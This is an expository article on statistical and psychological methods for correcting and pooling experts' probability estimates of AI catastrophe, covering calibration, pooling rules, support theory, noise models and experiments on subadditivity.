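# Correcting Experts' Stated Probabilities Before Combining Forecasts of AI Risk

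## Stated probabilities, and what correcting and combining them means

Estimates of the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe come mostly from asking people, because no such catastrophe has happened and there are no past cases to count. Researchers ask AI scientists, practised forecasters and members of the public for a probability, then combine the answers into a figure that a government or a company can use. A stated probability is the number a person gives. It may differ from what the person believes, and the belief may differ from what the evidence supports. Psychologists have found regular patterns in these gaps, and statisticians have devised adjustments for some of them. Correcting a stated probability means adjusting it to undo such a pattern. Pooling probabilities means combining several people's numbers into one.

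Figures that circulated in 2026 show why someone might want to both correct and combine experts' probabilities. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites two higher numbers, about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and reportedly 70% from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. The median expert on a standing panel gave 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, according to the panel's organizer in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

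An official who needs one number for a national risk register would be mistaken to average these figures, even if every expert were unbiased, because the experts were estimating different things. Irving gave no time horizon in the statement that Klainerman cites. Williams's estimate covers the next three years and is conditional on there being neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. The panel's figures are for an event in which more than 10% of people die within five years, which need not mean extinction.

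A survey avoids this problem by asking everyone the same question, but experts still disagree. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports how 1,321 AI researchers answered a 2023 survey question about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so an official who chooses the mean reports about three times the risk of one who chooses the median. A December 2024 survey drew 1,489 answers with a median of 10% and a mean of 18%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that the middle half of answers to that survey ran from 1% to 25%, and asks what a non-expert is supposed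 to do with such numbers.

### Calibration and coherence

Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) give the standard example in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*. Calibration is perfect if, of all the events to which a forecaster gave a probability of 0.8, four out of five happened. In practice, researchers sort forecasts into bins, such as 10% to 20%, and compare the stated probability in each bin with the share of events that happened.

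This takes many questions. Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who have done well on similar questions. For its calibration score, Hanea and Nane (2019), in *Calibrating experts’ probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*, cite a rule of thumb that each bin should hold enough questions to expect at least four events to happen and at least four not to. By that rule, a bin centred on 15% needs 27 questions, one at 1% needs 400, and one at 0.1% needs 4,000. Hanea and Nane expect most studies to manage tens of questions at best.

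Stated probabilities are coherent if they follow the rules of probability, which a researcher can check without waiting for any outcome. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert gave 10% to an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and 15% to a catastrophe from any cause, both assuming rapid AI progress. An individual who gave 15% to the first and 10% to the second would be incoherent, because catastrophes from any cause include AI-related ones.

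A forecaster can be coherent and still badly calibrated. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 young firms a 30% chance of failing within the year and a 70% chance of surviving. The two numbers sum to 100%, as the rules of probability require, but if five firms fail, the forecast failure rate was six times the actual rate. The rules only require a person's probabilities to be consistent with each other, and most consistent sets of probabilities are far from the truth.

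Incoherence, on the other hand, proves that something is wrong. If a person gives 10% to an AI catastrophe, but 8% and 7% to two mutually exclusive ways it could happen, those two alone add up to 15%. At least one of the three numbers must change, but it's impossible to tell which from the numbers alone.

Good calibration is not enough either. If home teams in a league win half their matches, someone who gives the home team a 50% chance every time is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help predict which matches home teams will win. Hanea and colleagues therefore score informativeness separately, by how far an expert's forecasts lie from 50%. This measure doesn't depend on outcomes, so an expert can score as highly informative and still be quite wrong.

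### Odds, log-odds and two scores

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p). A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, or one to four. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is −1.39 for 20%, zero for 50%, and +1.39 for 80%. The choice of scale matters most for small probabilities. On the percentage scale, 1% and 0.1% look almost the same, but their log-odds, −4.60 and −6.91, are as far apart as those of 50% and 91%.

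Scores measure how accurate forecasts were, and lower is better for both scores described here. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The logarithmic score, written here as a penalty, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. The same forecast scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not. Under either score, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe.

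The Brier and logarithmic scores differ sharply for probabilities near 0% or 100%. Suppose exactly one event happens across 1,000 questions, and one forecaster says 1% every time, ten times too high, while another says 0.1%. Their Brier scores sum to 1.08 and 1.00, a difference too small to detect in any realistic sample. Their logarithmic penalties sum to 14.6 and 7.9. The drawback of this sensitivity is that a forecast of 0% receives an infinite penalty if the event happens, and some of the researchers in the 2023 survey answered 0%.

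Hanea and colleagues point out that an average Brier score also depends on how uncertain the events were, so it can only be used to compare people who answered the same questions. They describe how to split the average into two parts. The calibration part is the squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency in each bin of forecasts with similar stated probabilities, averaged over all forecasts. The remainder reflects how well the forecaster sorted likely events from unlikely ones. A correction that relabels the bins, so that everything marked 30% becomes 5%, can shrink the calibration part but cannot improve the sorting.

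### Three rules for pooling

*Aggregating predictions from experts* (McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues, 2019) traces the use of averaging to combine judgements to Francis Galton, who showed in 1907 that the plain average of a crowd's estimates was more accurate than individual estimates. In 1961 Stone extended the idea to probability distributions with unequal weights, calling this an opinion pool.

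For two experts at 1% and 50%, the mean and median are both 25.5%, since the median of two numbers is their mean. The geometric mean of their odds, 1/99 and 1, is the square root of 1/99, or about 0.1005, which converts to a probability of 9.1%. Averaging their log-odds and converting back to a probability gives the same answer.

| Experts' probabilities | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
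|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 50% | 25.5% | 25.5% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% and 50% | 25.1% | 25.1% | 3.1% |
| 1%, 2% and 50% | 17.7% | 2% | 5.6% |

If the more sceptical expert drops from 1% to 0.1%, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls by about two thirds. The mean therefore depends mostly on the highest forecasts, while the geometric mean of odds also responds to differences among very small ones. However, a single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero, and if another person answers 100%, it is undefined. The 2023 survey contains both answers, so anyone applying this rule to it must first decide what to replace them with. The choice of rule remains in dispute, and McAndrew and colleagues find no agreed theory of how to combine experts' opinions.

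### From evidence to a pooled number

A person forms a belief from the evidence and states it as a number. An analyst then corrects that number and pools it with others to produce the figure in the risk register. Errors can enter at every step, and the remedy for an error at one step can do harm at another.

People's beliefs can stray from the evidence because they weigh it badly, and psychologists have competing theories of why. Beliefs also differ between people for legitimate reasons. Hanea and Nane attribute differences between experts' probabilities to differences in knowledge and mental models. They also report that expert status is not associated with an ability to give unbiased judgements.

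A person may then state a number that differs from their belief, partly because of how the question is worded. In the published report on the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and their co-authors found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the form of the question. Sometimes the number was never a probability of the event. A commenter on the forum post *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, objected that the institute had published a probability for a scenario of rapid AI progress when respondents had only been asked to predict what share of the panel would later judge that scenario the best match. No statistical correction could have repaired that error. The institute reworded the passage to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the scenario.

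Correction can go wrong when the analyst takes the size of the adjustment from a different kind of question. The usual method is recalibration, which fits a curve to forecasts whose outcomes are known and applies it to new ones. Suppose the curve multiplies log-odds by 1.5, which leaves 50% unchanged but pushes other probabilities away from it, turning 1% into 0.1%. That may be the right adjustment for elections if forecasters had learned to hedge on election questions. But the election data do not show whether a 1% forecast of human extinction is hedged in the same way.

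The order of the steps also matters when forecasts are combined with the mean. For the two experts at 1% and 50%, correcting first and then taking the mean gives 25.1%, while taking the mean first and then correcting gives 16.7%. With the geometric mean of odds, the result is 3.1% in either order, because multiplying every log-odds by 1.5 and then averaging is the same as averaging and then multiplying.

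Pooling can lose information even when no expert's probabilities are distorted. Suppose an event starts at even odds, and two experts each see an independent piece of evidence that multiplies the odds by four. Both are perfectly calibrated and say 80%. Someone who saw both pieces would reach odds of sixteen to one, or 94%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 80%, so events with a pooled probability of 80% would happen 94% of the time. McAndrew and colleagues cite a general result by Ranjan and Gneiting, who showed that a weighted average of calibrated forecast distributions is miscalibrated. Moving the pooled probability closer to 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, can recover some of the lost information. This adjustment corrects for the averaging and does not imply that the experts are biased.

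The analyst also decides, often without noticing, whose forecasts to combine. The organizers of a 2022 tournament reported in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the median domain expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, while the median among superforecasters, generalists chosen for strong records in earlier tournaments, was 1%. Irving's 50% comes from a series of video interviews. SMARTmania reports that the makers recruited through their own contacts and acknowledge that members of safety teams are over-represented. When respondents give several points on a curve instead of one probability, as in surveys on when AI will reach some milestone, the analyst must fit a distribution to each person's answers before combining them. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes judgement calls in both the fitting and the combining.

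### Noise and shared distortion

Stated probabilities contain two kinds of error, and averaging affects them differently. Random noise varies from person to person and from day to day, pushing some answers up and others down. Systematic distortion pushes most answers in the same direction.

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 1%, or log-odds of −4.60. Every respondent's log-odds are shifted upward by 1, and each respondent adds personal noise with a standard deviation of 2. Averaging the log-odds of 100 people reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.2 but leaves the shift at 1. The pooled answer will usually fall between 2.2% and 3.3%. With 10,000 people, it would be very close to 2.7%, still well above the 1% that the evidence supports.

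Language models' answers illustrate how averaging can reduce noise without removing shared error. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 models and found a median of 10.0%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Asking each model five times and averaging its answers removed much of the noise, raising the estimate's reliability from 0.54 for a single answer to 0.85 for the mean of five, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the models' answers are not independent of each other. Kauk thinks they probably reflect training data, including published expert polls, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. If those sources are too high or too low, the models would share the error, and their close agreement would not reveal it. The same caution applies, less strongly, to human experts who read each other's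 estimates.

Averaging probabilities can also turn noise into distortion. If the evidence supports 1% and two people err by 2 in opposite directions on the log-odds scale, they say 0.14% and 6.9%. The geometric mean of their odds gives 1%, but the mean of their probabilities is 3.5%, because a small probability can rise much further than it can fall. This could explain part of the gap between the survey's median of 5% and its mean of 16.2%, but real disagreement would produce the same gap, and we can't tell the two apart from the answers alone.

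### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theories of judgement predict the direction and shape of a distortion, which suggests what form a correction should take, but they cannot establish that a particular panel's probabilities are distorted. Laboratory experiments come closer to establishing this. If researchers randomly assign people to different descriptions of the same event and the groups' average probabilities differ, the description caused the difference, whatever the true probability is. Researchers can compare questioning methods in the same way to find out whether a better question prevents the distortion.

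Experiments with bets measure how much weight people give a probability when they choose, not how accurately they state it. A homeowner who believes the risk of flooding is 1% may buy insurance as if it were 5% and still state the belief accurately. Lowering the stated 1% to offset the behaviour would then introduce an error.

Testing directly whether a correction improves accuracy requires questions with known outcomes. Forecasting tournaments supply many of these, mostly about events that resolve within months or a few years. Corrections based only on coherence can be made without known outcomes. They can make a person's probabilities consistent with each other, but may leave them all too high or too low. Surveys of AI experts can show signs of a known distortion in answers about AI risk, and resolved forecasts about AI can show how well similar people have predicted nearer, more ordinary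 events.

None of these sources contains an observation of the catastrophe itself, and waiting to see whether it happens would help only a little. In 2022, domain experts gave a 3% probability of extinction caused by AI, and superforecasters gave 0.4%. The essay *The Extinction Tournament* discusses which group would have been right if humanity is still alive in 2100. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely to be right would, after seeing humanity survive, give the superforecasters' figure a 50.7% chance of being right.

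## Theories of how judgement distorts a probability

Before correcting a stated probability, an analyst needs some idea of what distorted it. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms. Some imply changing the question, others subtracting a constant from the answer, and others multiplying the answer's log-odds by a slope. The choice of remedy hardly matters for probabilities near 50%, but it can matter more than anything else the analyst does for the small probabilities that many experts give to AI catastrophes.

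### Support theory

Probability theory gives a probability to an event, however people describe it. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people instead give probabilities to descriptions, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, state the formula:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

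Here P(A, B) is the judged probability that A rather than B is true, given that exactly one of them is true. The support for A, s(A), is how strong the person thinks the evidence is for A as described. This support may come from data, such as a homicide rate, or from an impression, such as how closely a student resembles the stereotype of an engineer.

A general description of an event has no more support than a list of the ways it could happen. The support for "homicide" is at most the support for "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger", which is at most the sum of the support for the two parts judged separately. Replacing the description with the list is called unpacking. Koehler and colleagues suggest that the list may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or draw their attention to ones they would have passed over. Unpacking the event raises its judged probability,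 and unpacking the alternative lowers it.

Suppose a respondent's support is 1 for "AI catastrophe" and 99 for "no AI catastrophe", which gives a probability of 1%. If a list of scenarios doubles the support for catastrophe, the probability becomes 2/101, or about 2%. The same doubling would raise a probability of 50% to 67%. In both cases the odds double, so the log-odds rise by 0.69.

An analyst who knew this multiplier could divide it out, but it varies with the wording and the respondent, and support theory does not give its value. The theory also does not show which description produces the more accurate answer. The higher number may be more accurate if the list reminded respondents of a real danger. The remedy is therefore to change the question, for instance by describing the event and its alternative in equal detail.

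People also tend to neglect possibilities that a question doesn't list. Koehler and colleagues consider a student who must be studying one of four subjects. If the evidence supports all four equally, each should get a probability of 25%. But someone judging economics compares it with "not economics", and might give that vague alternative only half the support of the three subjects it contains. Economics then gets 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%. If they judge the other subjects the same way, the four probabilities sum to 160%.

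Koehler and colleagues propose that people neglect the alternatives more when they have strong evidence for the hypothesis they are judging. Evidence that fits all the hypotheses would then raise the probability people give to each one. Koehler and colleagues call this the enhancement effect. Similarly, after news of an AI system that is good at both biology and hacking, respondents to an AI risk survey who are asked separately about engineered pandemics and cyberattacks might raise both probabilities by more than the news justifies.

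### Equal shares for the listed categories

Someone who knows nothing about K mutually exclusive possibilities might reasonably give each a probability of 1/K, called the ignorance prior. Fox and Rottenstreich found in 2003 that people's answers typically lean toward this value, according to *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*. Fox and Clemen extended the idea to decision analysis in 2005. A simple version of the model is:

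stated probability = (1 − λ)p + λ/K

In this formula, p is the probability that the person's evidence supports, and λ, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the strength of the pull toward equal shares.

Suppose p is 2% for an AI catastrophe and λ is 0.2. If the question lists only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the stated probability of catastrophe is 11.6%. If it splits catastrophe into three kinds, making four categories, the stated probabilities of the three kinds add up to 16.6%. If it instead splits only "no catastrophe", into four outcomes, the stated probability of catastrophe is 5.6%. The evidence is the same in all three cases. The probabilities on each list sum to 100%, so an analyst who saw only one list would find nothing incoherent in it.

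To correct a stated probability for the pull toward an equal split across K categories, the analyst subtracts λ/K and divides by 1 − λ, where λ is the strength of the pull. The analyst can estimate λ without known outcomes. If randomly assigned groups answered 11.6% when shown two categories and 5.6% when shown five, the 6-point gap would equal λ(1/2 − 1/5), so λ would be 0.2. This assumes that the pull is equally strong for both lists and that respondents think in the listed categories rather than their own. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (Prava, Clemen and colleagues, 2016) adds two more terms to the mixture for surveys completed online or in a workbook, because respondents also anchor on their earlier answers.

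### Noise in recall

Random errors have more room to raise a probability near 0% than to lower it, and the reverse near 100%. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) used random error to explain why people's stated probabilities avoid the extremes. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, developed a version of this explanation that makes exact predictions.

In their model, a person judges the chance of rain by recalling past days and counting the rainy ones. The person misreads each memory with probability d, taking a rainy day for a dry one or the reverse. If a share p of the remembered days were rainy, the person correctly counts 1 − d of those and wrongly counts d of the others. The mean answer is therefore:

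(1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d

With d = 0.05, an event with a probability of 10% gets an average estimate of 14%. The average estimates for three mutually exclusive events at 10% each therefore sum to 42%. The event that one of the three happens has a probability of 30% and gets an average estimate of 32%. Noise alone therefore produces subadditivity, in which the parts get more probability than the whole, even when listing the parts reminds no one of anything. In general, the average estimates for n parts sum to (n − 1)d more than the average estimate for the whole. The estimates for an event and its opposite still sum to 100% on average, because noise raises one by as much as it lowers the other.

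Costello and Watts's best evidence comes from sums in which the noise should cancel. For any two events, the probabilities of A and of B add up to the same total as those of "A and B" and "A or B". Each side has two answers, so both should contain the same amount of added noise. When 83 people judged pairs of weather events in Ireland, the two sides differed by an average of only 0.66 points on a 100-point scale, even though about half of the answers for "A and B" were higher than the answer for one of the two events alone. A second experiment used sums in which some of the noise, d, should remain. Those that should leave one d averaged 25 points, and those that should leave two averaged 51. It is hard to see how people using a separate rule of thumb for each question would produce this pattern.

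These results put d at about 0.25 for weather questions. If the model applies to AI researchers judging extinction, d must be lower for them. Under the model, the mean answer can never fall below d, even for an event that everyone thinks is impossible. The mean answer in the 2023 survey was 16.2%, so d is at most 0.162 for that question and could be much lower.

The implied correction is to subtract d from the stated probability and divide the result by 1 − 2d. Analysts can estimate d for each person from the sums in which the noise does not fully cancel, again without knowing any outcomes. Costello and Watts made six such estimates per participant, which correlated with one another at 0.79 on average.

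However, this correction is for averages, and can make a single forecast worse. Suppose someone forecasts 300 events, 100 each with true probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. They usually state the true probability, but they say 50% for 20 of the events at 10% and 20 of those at 90%, and they say 10% for ten of the events at 50% and 90% for another ten. Their mean forecast for events with a true probability of 10% is 18%, as the formula gives for d = 0.1, and reversing the formula turns a forecast of 10% into 0%. But we should expect 13 of the 90 events they forecast at 10% to happen, or about 14%, so the correction lowers a forecast that was already too low.

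A forecast of 10% is often low partly by chance. Averaging many people's answers to the same question removes these chance errors but leaves the shared pull toward 50%, which the formula undoes.

### The Bayesian sampler

The same average can arise without any misreading. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, suppose that a person remembers or imagines N cases and finds the event in S of them. Answering S/N would be rash when N is small, since someone who has seen only one throw at a coconut, and saw it hit, should not conclude that every throw will hit. The person therefore adds β imaginary cases with the event and β without it, and answers (S + β)/(N + 2β). With β = 1, someone who has seen that one hit puts the probability of a hit at 2/3 instead of 1.

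The mean answer is p × N/(N + 2β) + β/(N + 2β), which is the noise formula with d = β/(N + 2β). With N = 18 imagined cases and β = 1, d = 0.05.

On this account, the pull toward 50% is a sensible allowance for a small sample, and removing it from one person's answer would usually make that answer less accurate. Averaging many people's answers causes a problem because each person makes the allowance separately. If an event has a 1% probability and 100 people each imagine 18 cases, their mean answer is 5.9%. Someone who had all 1,800 cases, including 18 in which the event happened, would make the allowance once and answer 1.05%. Subtracting d from the panel's mean and rescaling gives 1%. This correction works only if people imagine cases independently, which experts who have read the same few scenarios probably do not.

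Nobody remembers an AI catastrophe, so a respondent who judged the probability of one by sampling would have to imagine every case. Very small answers are hard to reach this way. Zhu and colleagues estimate β at 0.27 from how often people use different probability phrases in ordinary English. With that value, a respondent would have to imagine about 270 cases, none of them a catastrophe, to answer 0.1%. A forecaster who says 0.1% more likely reached that number another way, such as by multiplying several probabilities together. Zhu and colleagues allow that people may reason about coins and dice without sampling.

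### A straight line in log-odds

Gonzalez and Wu in 1999, and Zhang and Maloney in 2012, described distorted probabilities with a curve that is a straight line on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of stated probability = γ × log-odds of p + c

A slope γ below 1 pulls answers toward 50%, and the constant c shifts them all up or down. With γ = 0.87 and c = 0, for example, 20% becomes 23% and 80% becomes 77%. The correction subtracts c and then divides by γ. Dividing by a γ below 1 pushes probabilities away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing. The slope usually comes from recalibration.

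The function describes the distortion but doesn't explain it, so an analyst who fits c and γ still doesn't know which mechanism produced it. Unpacking, which multiplies the odds, would change c. Noise would lower γ, at least for probabilities near the middle.

*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for such curves. In this model, the mind encodes a probability as a noisy signal, most precise near 0% and 100%, and interprets the signal using its expectations about which probabilities will occur. The model predicted new data better than log-odds curves did in tasks where people judged frequencies, priced lotteries or chose between gambles. When Tong and colleagues changed the mix of probabilities in a task about dots, people's expectations shifted to match, but the signal remained most precise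 near 0% and 100%.

If forecasters' minds work in a similar way, the distortion depends partly on which probabilities they usually encounter. That would be another reason to doubt that a slope fitted to election forecasts suits questions about extinction, though estimating a proportion of dots is very different from forecasting elections or extinction.

### Where the models disagree

With two categories, the equal-shares formula becomes (1 − λ)p + λ/2. This is the noise formula with λ = 2d, so answers to a single yes-or-no question fit both accounts equally well. The two accounts differ with more categories. If five categories cover every possibility, the equal-shares answers sum to 100%, but separate answers with noise of d = 0.05 sum to 115% on average. A survey that forces answers to sum to 100% would hide this difference.

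In a noise model with a fixed d, the probabilities of the student's four possible subjects should have the same total whatever the evidence (110% if d = 0.05). But Koehler and colleagues found that the total was higher when the student had taken a course typical of social science, such as statistics, than when the course was French literature. Noise could explain this enhancement effect only if d varied with the evidence.

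Neither support theory nor the noise model predicts that unpacking an event into unlikely examples lowers its judged probability. Zhu and colleagues cite experiments in which naming unusual examples lowered the probability people gave to the whole event. *The samplr package* also describes lower answers when a question includes unlikely examples than when it includes likely ones. Support theory implies that unpacking can only raise an answer or leave it unchanged. In the noise model, a single answer depends on the event and not on how the question describes it, so unpacking should not change it. Zhu and colleagues propose that the examples determine where people begin searching for cases, so someone prompted with rare cases looks for more of them and finds few.

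Far-fetched illustrations in surveys on AI risk could therefore lower the answers compared with using no illustrations, while plausible ones could raise them. Subtracting a fixed amount would not correct both kinds of survey, so it is better to test the illustrations on separate groups before using them.

Support theory and the simple noise model both imply that the probabilities people give for an event and its opposite sum to 100% on average. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* (Idson, Krantz and colleagues) reports sums both above and below 100%, and *A note on superadditive probability judgment* (Macchi, Osherson and Krantz) identifies conditions in which the sums fall below it. A survey can check for such departures by asking some respondents for the chance of catastrophe and others for the chance of avoiding it. If the two means do not sum to 100%, symmetric noise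 alone cannot explain the answers.

The noise model and the Bayesian sampler differ in how they treat conditional probabilities, such as the chance of ice given frost. Suppose ice and frost each have a probability of 10%, and ice has a probability of 90% when there is frost. Ice then occurs on 1.1% of frost-free days. An analyst who calculates the overall chance of ice from the days with and without frost should get 10% again.

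Under the sampler with d = 0.05, the person pulls each of these probabilities toward 50% separately. The direct answer for ice averages 14%, but calculating it from the average answers to the other questions gives 17.2%. In Costello and Watts's model, the two figures agree on average because the person counts both kinds of day from the same noisy memories. Zhu and colleagues tested four sums that should average zero under the noise model, using two pairs of closely related weather descriptions, and seven of the eight averages differed from zero. For loosely related pairs, most of the sums averaged about zero, as the noise model implies, but the sampler's predictions were also close to zero.

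Repeated answers to the same question could also help distinguish the models. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that these answers should vary most for middling probabilities if people are Bayesian samplers. In Costello and Watts's original model, they vary equally at every probability.

Distortion in conditional probabilities matters because some estimates of AI risk multiply a chain of them, and the product can end up too low or too high. If a catastrophe needs six steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, its probability is 26%. With d = 0.05, the sampler turns each 80% into 77%, and the product falls to 21%. If the catastrophe needs three steps at 20% each, its probability is 0.8%, but the sampler turns each 20% into 23%, and the product rises to 1.2%.

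### What the corrections do to small probabilities

The table shows three corrections to a panel's mean answer. The noise correction uses d = 0.05, and the equal-shares correction uses λ = 0.1 with four categories. The log-odds correction uses a slope of 0.87, so it matches the noise correction for events at 20%, 50% and 80%.

| Mean stated probability | Noise | Equal shares | Log-odds slope |
|---|---|---|---|
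| 23% | 20.0% | 22.8% | 20.0% |
| 14% | 10.0% | 12.8% | 11.0% |
| 6% | 1.1% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| 2% | −3.3% | −0.6% | 1.1% |
| 1% | −4.4% | −1.7% | 0.5% |

Forecasts of events with probabilities between 20% and 80% would give an analyst little basis for choosing between the noise and log-odds corrections. When a panel's stated probability is 6%, however, one correction gives nearly four times the risk of the other. At stated probabilities of 2% and below, subtracting a constant produces negative probabilities.

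A negative corrected probability is informative if the stated probability is a mean over many people. Under the noise model, the mean answer cannot be below d, so a large panel with a mean of 1% cannot have a d of 0.05, and an analyst who used that value took it from people or questions of a different kind. One person's answer can fall below d by chance, so a negative result for an individual is much weaker evidence that d is wrong.

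Replacing negative values with zero creates other errors. Suppose nine experts say 1% and one says 50%. Their mean is 5.9%, which the noise correction reduces to 1%. If the analyst instead corrects each answer first and replaces the negative results with zero, the mean is 5% and the geometric mean of odds is zero.

Even when the result is positive, it depends heavily on the exact value of d. A panel mean of 6% becomes 2.2% if d is 0.04, 1.1% if d is 0.05, and 0.6% if d is 0.055.

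## Experiments on stated probabilities: subadditivity and the effect of categories

Support theory, the equal-shares account and the noise model all predict that the structure of a question will change the answers. Psychologists have tested this on students, physicians, traders and decision analysts, usually by giving different versions of one question to randomly chosen groups. The effects are often large, but their size varies so much from question to question that an analyst can't measure the distortion on one topic and subtract it from answers on another.

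### Parts and wholes

The best-known experiment, from *Support Theory*, concerns causes of death. Participants gave a 58% probability that a death was due to natural causes. When the question split natural causes into three kinds, they gave 18% to cancer, 22% to heart disease and 33% to other natural causes, for a total of 73%.

Noise alone could produce this gap, since an error rate of 7.5% would account for all 15 points under Costello and Watts's model. Experiments that change only the description of a single event are therefore more informative. *Diversity Effects in Probability Judgment* describes one about a criminal trial, which Rottenstreich and Tversky published in 1997. Each person gave only one probability, so no estimates were added together. One group judged the probability that the trial would not end in a guilty verdict. The other group judged the probability of an acquittal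 or a hung jury, which is the same event, and gave a higher median.

Participants might also treat the question as a hint, reasoning that a researcher would not ask about an outcome unless it was fairly likely. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking each participant what percentage of couples have a given number of children, where the number was the last digit of the participant's telephone number. Participants knew that the number was arbitrary, but the average percentages still summed to more than 100%.

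The excess tends to grow with the number of parts, according to *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a paper on a later version of the sampling model. Tversky and Koehler also found that the excess was larger when people judged the probability of a single case than when they judged a frequency, such as how many people in a group will die of cancer.

### Physicians' forecasts for one patient

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) described a 67-year-old man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University. Each physician judged the probability of one of four outcomes. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. The man must have exactly one of these outcomes, but the averages sum to 164%. With about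 13 physicians per outcome, the 95% confidence interval for the sum is wide, from 134% to 194%.

A fixed amount of noise cannot explain these answers. In Costello and Watts's model, the average answers for four outcomes add up to 164% only if the error rate is 32%, and then no average answer can fall below 32%. The average for dying in hospital was below 16%. The hint explanation also looks weak here, because the physicians knew that their colleagues were judging other outcomes.

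Another possibility is that people overrate whatever outcome they are asked about. Redelmeier and colleagues tested this by giving the same case to 149 medical students in Toronto. Half judged the probability that the man would survive his hospital stay, and the other half judged the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which sum to 99%. If people overrated every outcome they judged, this sum would also have been well above 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues conclude that people overrate what a question specifies. When there are only two outcomes, naming one effectively specifies the other.

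The wording of a case can also affect medical decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a woman with lupus who had a fever and a headache. All the students got the same facts about the patient and read that many diagnoses were possible. Half saw sinusitis as the only example, while the rest also saw four conditions inside the skull. In the first group, 20% recommended a head scan, compared with 32% in the second.

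Letting people answer in words does not solve the problem. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, respondents judged the probabilities of several possible diagnoses using one of three response scales, one of which was purely verbal. On every scale the answers added up to too much, and the excess was greater for longer lists of diagnoses.

### Causes missing from a list

A fault tree is a diagram that branches from a failure into its possible causes. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people fault trees for a car that will not start, with a final branch for all other problems. When the researchers removed some main branches, the probability of those causes should have moved to "all other problems". Very little of it moved, so people hardly noticed that the causes were missing.

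Redelmeier and colleagues found a similar effect among 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford, who considered the case of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. One group divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other group's list also named appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. The second group gave these three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%. In the first group, "none of the above" covered the same possibilities but got only 50%.

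Most of the missing 19 points went to gastroenteritis, which got 16% on the long list and 31% on the short one. The remaining points, about 4, went to ectopic pregnancy. The doctors would have had the relevant knowledge, since pain in this part of the abdomen is a textbook sign of appendicitis.

Any list of routes to an AI catastrophe may leave one out, and the effect of the omission depends on the question. If respondents are asked to assume that a catastrophe has happened and to divide 100% among its possible causes, much of the omitted route's share will go to the listed routes, making them look more important than they should. If respondents instead give the probability of each route and the analyst adds these up, much of the omitted route's probability will be missing from the total.

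Judging the routes separately can push the total the other way. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 1% for each of five mutually exclusive routes, for a total of 5%. A survey lists three of them and adds "any other route". Respondents give each listed route 1.5%, which is too high, and give the last category 0.5% instead of 2%. The total is still 5%, although all four estimates are wrong. If the survey also listed the other two routes and respondents gave each of them 1.5%, the total would rise to at least 7.5%, so the more complete list would make the total less accurate.

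### How far expertise helps

In five studies reported in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen found that people's probabilities leaned toward an even split among whatever categories the question used, whether those were separate events or ranges of a continuous quantity. The tendency was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis, whose work includes asking others for probabilities, still showed it. Fox and Clemen also argue that the usual explanations of the fault-tree results, such as named causes coming to mind more easily, cannot fully account for this tendency.

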